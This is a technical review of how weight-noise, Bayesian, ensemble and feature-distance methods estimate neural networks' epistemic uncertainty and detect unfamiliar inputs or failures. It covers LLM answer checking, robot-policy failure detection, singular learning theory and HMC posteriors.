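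When they added heavy noise to medical images, ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers. Bayesian adapters became much less confident in theirs, but temperature scaling was competitive with them here too. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input and cannot detect a noisy image. Lower confidence in wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that a method detected anything unusual.

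Two other experiments fit the idea of epistemic uncertainty better. In the first, the Bayesian adapters had better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning when the Winogrande training set was small, and the advantage disappeared as the set grew. In the second, models matched a graph to its formula and chose their own training examples, ten at a time. All the Bayesian adapters except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower test loss than the non-Bayesian models. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly because it had so few examples. If so, posterior-shaped noise is hardest to get right when data are scarce, which is when it should be most useful.

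The sampling methods in these tests ran the whole model ten times per input. Laplace-LoRA avoided that, but it was still slower than an ordinary adapter, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. TFB's search for σ took 20 minutes on the smallest dataset, compared with 6 minutes to fine-tune the adapter. On the largest, the search took 24 minutes and fine-tuning took 108.

### Weight noise and wrong answers

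*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether disagreement can pick out wrong answers, which calibration doesn't show. The test used long solutions to math problems. Without any fine-tuning, the method adds low-rank random noise to the query and key matrices of a language model's attention layers. It then compares the altered models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer the original model has already written.

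TokUR calculates two scores for each token and sums each over the answer. The epistemic score is the mutual information, which measures how much the altered models disagree. The aleatoric score is the average entropy of their individual predictions. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones with two Llama models. Log-likelihood uses the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Self-Certainty measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens is from uniform.

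| Model and test | Log-likelihood | Self-Certainty | TokUR, disagreement | TokUR, average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.690 | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.750 |
| 1B, MATH500 (competition problems) | 0.554 | 0.712 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 0.722 | 0.806 | 0.783 | 0.810 |
| 8B, MATH500 | 0.554 | 0.764 | 0.829 | 0.824 |
| 8B, DeepScaleR (harder problems) | 0.528 | 0.767 | 0.849 | 0.853 |

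TokUR beat plain token probability by a wide margin on the harder problems. But average entropy did about as well as disagreement. When the noise is weak, average entropy is nearly the same as the entropy of the unaltered model. Both scores are also sums, so they tend to be higher for longer answers. If wrong solutions are longer, part of the gain comes from length and would not require noise.

Average entropy was a better guide to accuracy than disagreement when a Qwen model with 3 billion weights wrote factual text. Overall, 52.4% of the model's claims were correct. In the half of its responses with the lowest average entropy, 61.5% of claims were correct. In the half with the least disagreement, only 45.3% were, so choosing responses at random would have worked better than choosing those with low disagreement.

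Liu and colleagues add noise to a model's activations, the values its units pass on. This is approximately the same as changing the bias weights. For each answer, they draw one random vector and add it in roughly the top third of the layers. They generate ten answers this way, also sampling words at random as usual, and use the entropy of the ten final answers as the score. The noise is the same size for every unit, so to first order it does not depend on the training data, and the same is true of noise that is the same size for every weight.

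They tested six models with 2 to 13 billion weights. For Llama-3.2-3B, the noise raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.827 on GSM8K, but only from 0.774 to 0.785 on trivia questions. Generating ten answers with noise did not take noticeably longer than generating ten without it, though generating ten takes much more computation than generating one.

These gains are over repeated sampling, not over token probability. On trivia questions with a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, an entropy score that uses token probabilities reached 0.793 without noise, while the entropy of the final answers reached 0.751 with noise. The results also depend on tuning, since Liu and colleagues chose the strength of the noise separately for each model and dataset. When they used one relative strength for all three datasets tested with Llama-3.2-3B, its GSM8K result fell from 0.827 to 0.799.

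### Reasoning errors and missing facts

Noise can also help to find where a language model's reasoning goes wrong. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, instead of the weights. They measure how much the log probability of each later token varies. To first order, its variance is again the noise variance times the squared length of a gradient, now taken with respect to the embeddings.

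One experiment collected 300 math solutions containing errors from an 8-billion-weight Llama model and flagged the 10% of steps with the highest scores. The flagged steps included the first wrong one in 19% of the solutions when the score was token probability, 27% with TokUR, 40% with random embedding noise, and 45% with a change chosen to make the whole solution less likely. Each step's score was its highest token score, so answer length did not affect the comparison, and TokUR's weight noise does seem to add information beyond token probability here.

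Changing the weights added little time. Writing a solution took 12.8 seconds on average, while twenty rounds of random noise took another 0.9 seconds and the chosen change took 0.3 seconds.

The method did much worse at finding false claims in biographies. The best approach was to have the model write several versions and check which claims recurred, which gave AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.89 for three models. No other method exceeded 0.72. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts depend little on the preceding text, so disturbances to it hardly affect them.

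Together with TokUR's result on factual text, this is evidence against treating disagreement as a measure of what the model hasn't learned. Disagreement under noise was better at detecting calculation errors than at detecting false facts, such as a wrong birthplace in a biography, even though false facts are clearer cases of something the model hasn't learned.

### Failure detection in robot policies

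Many robot controllers output movements and no probabilities, so the softmax baseline isn't available. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied weight noise to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot arm's next movements. Their method, PFD, changes one matrix in every transformer layer except the first, in the part of the model that interprets the images and the instruction. The change to each matrix is

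ΔW = (σ/√n)ABᵀ

where n is the number of inputs to the matrix, σ sets the strength, and A and B each have 64 columns of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each entry of ABᵀ is a sum of 64 products with variance 1, so each entry of ΔW has variance 64σ²/n. Different entries are uncorrelated. To first order, PFD therefore gives the same result as equal noise, and the low rank only saves memory.

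PFD compares five versions of the model, the original and four altered ones, and keeps the same four alterations for a whole run. The robot always follows the original. At each decision, PFD calculates the variance of the planned movements across the five versions and averages it over ten time steps and seven dimensions of movement. It then averages the five most recent values. A run's score is the highest of these five-value averages.

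Lee and Har tested PFD on 6,000 simulated runs, 500 in each of 12 settings. The settings combine four groups of tasks with three kinds of shift: objects in new positions, a new background scene, or objects with a new color, texture or size. The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones.

Action sampling is the most direct comparison with PFD. π0.5 generates movements from random starting noise. Action sampling varies that noise and keeps the weights fixed, while PFD varies the weights and keeps the noise fixed. ACE measures the entropy of the arm positions in the movements produced by action sampling. RND (random network distillation) trains a small network to copy a fixed random network on familiar data, and the copying error measures novelty.

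| Shift, tasks | Runs that succeeded | PFD | Action sampling | ACE | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, spatial | 43.8% | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.815 |
| Position, object | 21.0% | 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.604 |
| Position, goal | 32.8% | 0.891 | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.859 |
| Position, long | 11.0% | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.911 | 0.614 |
| Scene, spatial | 42.2% | 0.823 | 0.794 | 0.888 | 0.927 |
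| Scene, object | 75.8% | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.559 |
| Scene, goal | 51.6% | 0.874 | 0.736 | 0.906 | 0.832 |
| Scene, long | 70.8% | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.921 | 0.747 |
| Object, spatial | 97.8% | 0.947 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.968 |
| Object, object | 93.6% | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.848 | 0.630 |
| Object, goal | 84.8% | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.951 | 0.732 |
| Object, long | 66.6% | 0.878 | 0.849 | 0.914 | 0.542 |
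| Average | | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.736 |

PFD beat action sampling in all 12 settings, which is good evidence that changing the weights adds information. Its lead over ACE is less certain. Each was the best method in five settings, and their averages are 0.886 and 0.880 if we leave out the position shift for object tasks, where ACE did worse than guessing.

This test measures how well PFD predicts failure, not how well it detects novelty. Every run in a setting has the same kind of shift, so a score that depended only on the shift would be about the same for all of them and have an AUROC near 0.5. To do better, PFD had to give higher scores to the runs that failed. In one example, the arm picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had been during training, and PFD's score rose above the alarm threshold before the task failed.

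Two features of the test make the figures less certain. One setting has a success rate of 97.8%, so it contains only 11 failures. Failed runs also tend to last longer, because the robot keeps trying until its time runs out. A maximum over more steps is usually higher, which could raise the AUROC of every method in the table.

Lee and Har set the alarm threshold using 50 successful runs under familiar conditions. They scored each method by averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of successes in which it raised no alarm. PFD scored 0.760 and action sampling 0.712. In the failures each method caught, PFD raised the alarm 56% of the way through a run on average and action sampling 49%, though these figures cover different sets of settings.

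### Choosing the strength of the noise

The number of altered models made little difference. Comparing the original model with one altered version gave an average AUROC of 0.852, against 0.866 with four.

The strength of the noise, σ, mattered much more. On familiar long tasks, π0.5 did best at σ = 0.6, with an AUROC of 0.892. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, did best at σ = 0.05, with an AUROC of 0.958. The two models have noise in different components, so their best values need not match, but a twelvefold difference means engineers have to tune σ for each model.

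The same model can also need a different noise strength after more training. For a test on a real robot arm, Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup in a box. They then tried several strengths on 20 successful and 10 failed runs. The AUROC was 0.750 at σ = 0.1, 0.655 at 0.2 and 0.400 at 0.3. The last result is worse than guessing, even though 0.3 is only half the strength that worked in simulation. Finding the right strength took examples of failure, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. A posterior would set the strength from the training data, but none of the methods in the comparison did this.

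The final test replaced the green cup with a black one and included 30 successes and 20 failures. PFD's AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.803 for action sampling and 0.716 for ACE. RND had the highest AUROC, 0.948, although it had been far behind in simulation. Lee and Har suggest that with a single task in a fixed workspace, the robot is more likely to fail in situations that look unfamiliar.

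## What the curvature at one minimum leaves out

Most of the methods so far start from one trained network and vary its weights within a small region, so they can miss other minima that fit the training data equally well but predict something different. The Laplace approximation also assumes that the loss in that region is a quadratic bowl, which it may not be. Either simplification can lead to a wrong estimate of what the data leave open.

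A model with one weight illustrates both problems. For an input with two features, (a, b), it predicts w² × a + w × b. Suppose the only training example is (1, 0) with label 1. The model fits it whenever w² = 1, so the loss has two minima, w = 1 and w = −1. For the new input (0, 1), the first minimum predicts 1 and the second predicts −1.

The Laplace error bar doesn't reflect this disagreement. The curvature at each minimum is 4, so with a noise variance of 1 and no prior, the prediction at the first minimum is 1 ± 0.5. With 100 copies of the training example, that prediction becomes 1 ± 0.05, but the prediction at the other minimum is still −1.

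### Deep ensembles

Training a deep ensemble is a way to search for other minima. It involves training several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The average of their predictions is the ensemble's prediction, and their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In the one-weight example, random starting points would lead to each minimum about half the time, so five networks would all reach the same one about 6% of the time.

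Two different minima can represent the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the network's position in weight space but not its outputs. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) therefore compares networks by their predictions.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures of house numbers. For each method in the table, they took five networks and added up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each network's predictions and the average prediction.

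| Source of the five networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one network | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight | 0.034 |

Separate runs disagreed more than twice as much as any group of networks from a single run. The two Gaussians did worst. Fort and colleagues fitted them to the weights from late in training, so they share SWAG's weakness in flat directions, which may partly explain the result. The comparison did not include a Laplace posterior.

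Taking larger steps away from one network would increase the disagreement, but Fort and colleagues found that samples around one solution were less accurate than separately trained networks with the same amount of disagreement. The difference in accuracy was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

Separate minima may be connected. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks, and Fort and colleagues confirmed that the predictions change along such a path while the accuracy stays nearly constant. The path is like the valley floor in the fruit shop, except that it bends, so a Gaussian centered on one point matches it only near that point, as in the ReLU example.

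### How much of the gap local methods can close

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested how well an ensemble can do if all its members lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. They trained one network partway, made five copies and finished training each copy with a different order of examples. The copies stayed close enough that averaging their weights did not reduce accuracy, whereas averaging the weights of separately trained networks reduced it by 54 to 72 percentage points.

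They also tried distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. Each copy stayed in its own basin while imitating a network from a different one. The table gives test accuracy for ResNets.

| Dataset | Average single network | One basin | One basin with distillation | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
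| TinyImageNet | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

On the two harder datasets, ordinary training within one basin achieved only about half of the ensemble's gain. With distillation, networks from a single basin nearly matched the ensemble, so the basin must contain much better combinations of networks than ordinary training found. For vision transformers, distillation closed less of the gap.

These accuracies probably overstate how well one basin can reproduce an ensemble's disagreement. On CIFAR-100, distillation made each network about 1.8 points more accurate. Averaging the five distilled networks added another 2.2 points, while averaging separately trained networks added 4.7. Averaging helps most when networks make different mistakes, so the distilled networks' mistakes were probably still much more alike than those of the separately trained networks. Lion and colleagues did not test OOD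 detection.

Methods can also combine local uncertainty with multiple minima. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) placed a Gaussian around each member of an ensemble, using either SWAG or a last-layer Laplace approximation. This helped single networks and small ensembles. With ten or more members, plain ensembles generally made better predictions on familiar data, while ensembles with Gaussians were still very slightly better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

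More disagreement among an ensemble's members doesn't guarantee better detection either. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network could match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates on OOD data, and that diversity among the members did not meaningfully contribute to those estimates. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training and prediction by its number of members. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), five members is a common choice, and adding more brings diminishing returns.

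### Minima without a quadratic shape

If we change the training label in the one-weight example from 1 to 0, the loss becomes ½w⁴. Its only minimum is at w = 0, where the second derivative is zero. Researchers call a minimum degenerate if the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Higher-order terms then determine how far the weights can move before the loss rises noticeably.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, measures this room by volume. The weights with a loss below ε lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2) if the loss is w², and between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4) if it is w⁴.

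| Highest loss allowed, ε | Width of the region for w² | Width of the region for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent of ε in this volume, which is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. A lower coefficient means the low-loss region shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. For a minimum with N weights and no zero eigenvalues, the coefficient is N/2 (*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, 2025). An exactly flat direction adds nothing to the coefficient, so the coefficient in the fruit shop example is ½ even though there are two weights.

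The difference matters for error bars. Suppose the model has 10,000 training examples with input (1, 0) and label 0, and the prior precision is 1. The curvature at the minimum is zero, so the Laplace approximation gives an error bar of ±1 for (0, 1), as if there were no data. The standard deviation of the exact posterior is about 0.07, and it would be 0.01 if the training loss were ½w². The data do constrain w, but the constraint tightens more slowly as examples are added than it would with a quadratic loss. The Laplace approximation therefore overstates the uncertainty here, whereas it understated it in the example with two minima.

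Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a large network, so researchers sample weights near the minimum and measure how much the loss rises on average. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the sampled region must be large enough to capture the minimum's volume but small enough to exclude other minima.

Unlike the Hessian, the LLC does not depend on the scale of the weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites a proof by Lau and colleagues that smooth changes of coordinates leave it unchanged. In the ReLU example, the LLC is ½ at both (1, 1) and (0.1, 10), although the trace of the Hessian is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second.

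The coefficient also affects how much probability the posterior gives to each minimum. It appears in Watanabe's free energy formula, which *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) uses. To leading order, the negative log probability of the region around a minimum is

nL + λ ln n + constant

where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss at the minimum and λ is the LLC. If two minima fit 50,000 examples equally well but their coefficients differ by 1, the posterior favors the one with the lower coefficient by a factor of roughly 50,000. A deep ensemble instead represents each minimum according to how often training reaches it. As *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) points out, even an infinitely large deep ensemble would not converge to the true posterior.

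Like sharpness, the LLC is one number for the whole model, so it can't show whether a particular input is unfamiliar. Its relationship with performance on new data is supported by experiments but has no theoretical guarantee, according to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026). *Patterning* (2026) uses the LLC together with susceptibilities, which connect the data to the structure inside a network. Susceptibilities are closer to what detection requires, but they address a different task from separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Another option would be to run a new input through the networks sampled to estimate the LLC and measure how much their predictions vary. This variation would include the effect of the higher-order terms.

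### Sampling the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weights from the posterior without assuming a particular shape for it. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over the penalized loss surface. In each round, the algorithm gives the ball a random push, tracks it for thousands of small steps, and accepts or rejects its final position. With enough rounds, the distribution of accepted positions matches the posterior.

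*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used HMC to sample from the posterior of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, so the method is useful for studying the posterior but too slow for practical use. The table compares the average prediction of the HMC samples with the predictions of ordinary networks. Its corrupted images have noise, blur and similar defects.

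| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

HMC was the most accurate of the three on ordinary images but slightly worse than a single network on corrupted ones. It detected OOD images slightly better than the ensemble, with AUROCs of 0.857 versus 0.853 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 versus 0.853 on house numbers. A specialized detector based on distances between features reached 0.882 and 0.991 on the same two datasets, so even a posterior that took a lot of computation was not the best way to recognize unfamiliar images.

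For most test images, a single HMC run found nearly as much variety in predictions as several runs did. This suggests the posterior has large connected regions that contain many different functions, as the curved paths between minima do. But Jordahn and colleagues note that other researchers have since questioned whether the runs explored the whole posterior.

### Pixels that are always black

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why HMC has poor accuracy on corrupted images. Its simplest example is MNIST, where the corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image.

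The first-layer weights connected to these pixels never affect the training loss, so they keep the prior's full spread if the prior treats them as independent of the other weights. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks them to zero instead.

The difference appears when noise brightens the corners. Suppose 100 of these pixels change from 0 to 1, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, as in Izmailov and colleagues' MNIST experiments. The total input to each hidden unit then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The bright pixels don't affect the ordinary network, because its weights on them are zero.

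Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't fully remove the disturbance. It would in a linear model, because the positive and negative changes cancel, but a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs. If its input would otherwise be zero, random changes with a standard deviation of 1 raise its average output to about 0.4. The bright corners therefore change the averaged prediction as well as the disagreement among the networks.

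The explanation for black pixels also applies to any combination of input features that has the same value in every training example. The corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps the prior's spread. In the fruit shop, every training basket has equal numbers of apples and pears, so the difference between the two prices keeps the prior's spread. Convolutional networks have the same problem with small patches of an image.

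Izmailov and colleagues tested this by looking at directions in which the training images hardly vary. The HMC weights along these directions had almost exactly the same spread as the prior, while ordinary training had set the weights close to zero. Noise added in the 50 directions with the least variation hurt HMC but barely affected the ordinarily trained network. Noise in the 50 directions with the most variation affected both about equally.

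This is strong evidence that flat directions can show what a network has not learned. The training data contain no information about what a bright corner means, the loss is exactly flat along the corresponding weights, and the sampled networks respond to bright corners in different ways. A detector could use their disagreement to flag the image.

The same experiments show that this can reduce accuracy. Under the prior, a bright corner can matter as much as the strokes of the digit, so the random response to the corner can outweigh useful evidence. On pixelated CIFAR-10 images, which people could still easily recognize, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network. Izmailov and colleagues considered the objection that such networks should only detect OOD inputs, not classify them. They replied that a good measure of uncertainty should not assign very high uncertainty to a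 slightly altered but recognizable image.

The problem also appeared without corruption when there were few training examples. With 50 MNIST digits, HMC's accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

Deep ensembles avoid the problem because weight decay shrinks the unused weights in every member. All the members then ignore bright corners, even though the data provide no evidence for doing so. Without weight decay, these weights would keep their random initial values, and the members' predictions could differ much as those of the HMC samples do. An ensemble can therefore be robust because it leaves out some of the uncertainty that HMC includes.

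Linearized Laplace also gives the unused weights the full variance of the prior, so bright corners widen the error bar. But the prediction is still centered on the trained network's output, which the corners don't affect.

### Changing the prior or the test images

Izmailov and colleagues proposed the EmpCov prior, which gives first-layer weights little spread in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, HMC was about as accurate as deep ensembles on corrupted images. The improvement comes from an added assumption that features that never varied in training don't matter. This assumption should also make a bright corner harder to detect through disagreement.

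The assumption behind the EmpCov prior can be a bad one for other kinds of shift. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct label in the training images but not in the test images. EmpCov reduced a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because those pixels varied a lot in training and the prior therefore allowed larger weights on them.

*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022) presents ShiftMatch, a method that leaves the posterior unchanged. At every layer, it adjusts the features of a batch of test images so that their averages and correlations match those of the training images. This raised HMC's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 24.6 percentage points and the ensemble's by 12.4, which brought the two about level. But ShiftMatch needs a batch of images with similar corruption, so it wouldn't help with a single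 strange input.

Wang and Aitchison also found that HMC without this adjustment was better than an ensemble at detecting out-of-distribution images. Its AUROC was 0.851 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.830 for the ensemble, and 0.874 for house numbers, compared with 0.788. So the same posterior can be worse at classifying corrupted images but better at recognizing unfamiliar ones.

HMC does not always lose accuracy on shifted data. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested small regression networks on parts of a function missing from the training data. In those tests, the accuracy of HMC with ReLU units was more robust than that of the other methods, but HMC required the most computation.

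An exact posterior's predictions for unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on the prior and the architecture. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact calculation is possible. With several common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay, so it was a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A crude approximation of the posterior could not be the cause, because the posterior was exact.

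## Why parameter uncertainty and novelty can come apart

A better approximation of the posterior would fix some of these failures, but perhaps not all of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would be the wrong tool for finding unfamiliar inputs, because it measures how firmly the data settle a prediction rather than whether an input comes from the same source as the data.

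### The argument from unlimited data

The argument has four steps:

1. A classifier's epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement about the label among the weights that the training data leave plausible.
2. The posterior over the weights narrows as the training set grows, and with unlimited data it shrinks to a point.
3. The disagreement is then zero for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set.
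4. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, because more pictures of cats and dogs don't turn an airplane into a cat or a dog.

With unlimited training data, a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would therefore miss every OOD input. Li and colleagues conclude that methods based on epistemic uncertainty get worse at detecting such inputs as familiar data accumulate.

The second step is the weakest, because a posterior narrows only in directions that the data constrain. More data of the same kind would not narrow the posterior for the price difference in the fruit shop, or for the weights on always-black pixels in Izmailov and colleagues' MNIST example.

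Detection measured by AUROC may still work when the data constrain every direction, because AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked. Suppose the shop's training set has n baskets with a single apple and n with a single pear. With a noise variance and prior precision of 1, the variance of the predicted cost is 1/(n + 1) for one apple and 5,000/(n + 1) for fifty apples and fifty pears. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 lowers the large basket's variance from about 50 to about 0.5, but it is still 5,000 times the variance for one apple. An alarm with a fixed variance threshold between 0.5 and 50 would stop flagging the large basket, while a detector that ranks baskets by variance would still rank it highest.

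The argument is still right that epistemic uncertainty can be tiny for a very unfamiliar input. With a million baskets of each kind, the error bar for the large basket is 7 cents, even though the shop may discount large orders.

Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They kept its features, trained a new last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and applied a Laplace approximation to that layer. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and performance fell toward that of a network with fixed weights.

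This setting favors their second step. A last layer with 512 features and three classes has only about 1,500 weights, which a large set of photographs can constrain, and the test leaves out uncertainty in all the earlier layers. Li and colleagues also plot the highest softmax probability after averaging over the posterior, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. As the posterior narrows, this probability becomes ordinary confidence, whereas a measure of disagreement alone might have kept its ranking. The experiment is good evidence that averaging over a last-layer posterior helps less as data accumulate, but weaker evidence for the general claim.

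### Distance in feature space

Some detectors ignore uncertainty about the weights. They use the network only to turn an input into features, usually the values entering the last layer, and measure how far these lie from the features of the training examples. A nearest-neighbor detector uses the distance to the closest training examples. The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean μ of each class's features and a covariance matrix Σ. Its score is the smallest value, over all classes, of

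(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

where h is the new input's feature vector. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training features hardly vary.

This is closer to the Laplace approximation than it looks. Take a last layer with one output, trained with squared error and noise variance 1. Its prediction gradient is h, and its Hessian is the sum of hhᵀ over the n training examples, or n times their average S. If S has an inverse and the prior is weak enough to ignore, the variance of the prediction is

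hᵀ(nS)⁻¹h = (1/n) × hᵀS⁻¹h

Apart from the factor 1/n, this is a Mahalanobis distance measured from zero instead of from a class mean. More data of the same kind shrink the error bar but leave the distance alone, so the distance escapes the objection about unlimited data. (In a classifier the match is looser, because the predicted probabilities also weight the training examples.)

Distance works fairly well in practice: the nearest-neighbor detector beat the softmax baseline on all four benchmarks in the comparison that accompanied FOLD.

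The main difficulty with the Mahalanobis detector is choosing which directions to include. Li and colleagues tested it on four ImageNet networks. When they kept only the directions most useful for a particular out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset, the detector's AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But those directions made detection worse on other OOD datasets, and an engineer can't choose directions for inputs that nobody has seen yet.

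### New objects with familiar features

Distances and error bars both fail when a network gives a new object the features of a familiar one, a problem known as feature collapse. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, with 95% accuracy. The task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for dogs was 0.537.

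Suppose a camera counts the fruit in the fruit shop and records a quince as a pear. The prediction gradient for a basket with one quince is then (0, 1), the same as for a basket with one pear. Every score computed from the two price weights is therefore the same for both baskets, including the gradient's component in flat directions, the per-input curvature, the disagreement and the error bar.

Scores that use the whole network have more to work with. If f is the output and h the feature vector, the derivative with respect to a weight w in an earlier layer is

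(∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂w)

Two inputs with the same features have the same first factor, but the second can differ because it depends on activations in earlier layers, where a dog and a cat may still be distinct. A whole-network score could therefore detect a dog that every last-layer score misses. So far, though, late layers have usually done better than the whole network, as they did for SCOD on CIFAR-10 and GradNorm on ImageNet.

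To estimate how much error comes from overlapping features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has access to both, so they treated the remaining error as a lower bound for every feature-based method. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside the thousand ImageNet-1K classes, this error was above 5% even for a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. However, the bound applies only to linear detectors that use last-layer features. A detector with a curved boundary or one that uses an earlier layer might do better.

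### Answers the model cannot express

A posterior assigns probability only to the sets of weights that the chosen model allows. A classifier for cats and dogs has no output for "neither", so every set of weights must assign an airplane to one class or the other. If they all label it "dog", the disagreement is zero. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) describes this as the difference between disagreement among existing hypotheses and ignorance about missing ones.

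The number of networks in an ensemble limits how much they can disagree. The mutual information among M equally weighted networks can't exceed log M, which is 1.61 for five networks, while the entropy of a prediction over ten classes can reach 2.30. Once the networks disagree completely, a more unusual input can't score higher. This seems a minor problem for detection, because it only affects the ranking of inputs near the limit.

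Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. The house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 images. The researchers then discarded the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Discarding by epistemic uncertainty gave worse results than discarding by aleatoric uncertainty or by the softmax baseline.

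One remedy is to add an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Aldomà and colleagues prefer to model the inputs as well as the labels, by multiplying the probability of an input by the probability of its label given that input. In their experiment, this product gave much better results when they used the true input density, which no deployed system would have.

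Even an exact density is not an ideal detector, as a small example from Li and colleagues shows. Familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2. A detector that flags inputs with low density under the true familiar distribution has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model of the familiar data, with its mean far below zero, has an AUROC of 0.92 because it happens to give large positive numbers the lowest density. The best detector depends on where the unfamiliar data lie, and the familiar data contain no information about that.

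### The epistemic uncertainty hole

These objections apply even to a perfect measure, and practical estimates also have errors. In theory, epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows and rise with the size of the network, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested both predictions by training networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the width of the layers and the number of training examples. They measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, computed from ensembles of ten networks and from 30 passes with dropout.

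On MNIST, uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was unusually low for large networks with few training examples, where it should have been highest. This is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy did not explain it, since larger networks were usually somewhat more accurate on the same data. In ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, adding data unexpectedly increased uncertainty when there were fewer than about a thousand training images.

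The hole affects how well networks detect unfamiliar data. Fellaji and Pennerath trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. Detection was worse than chance (AUROC below 0.5) for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. It worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data.

Small networks may fail partly because many examples can constrain most of their weights, as in the argument from unlimited data. But large networks succeed with a lot of data, which is evidence against the idea that adding familiar data always makes detection worse.

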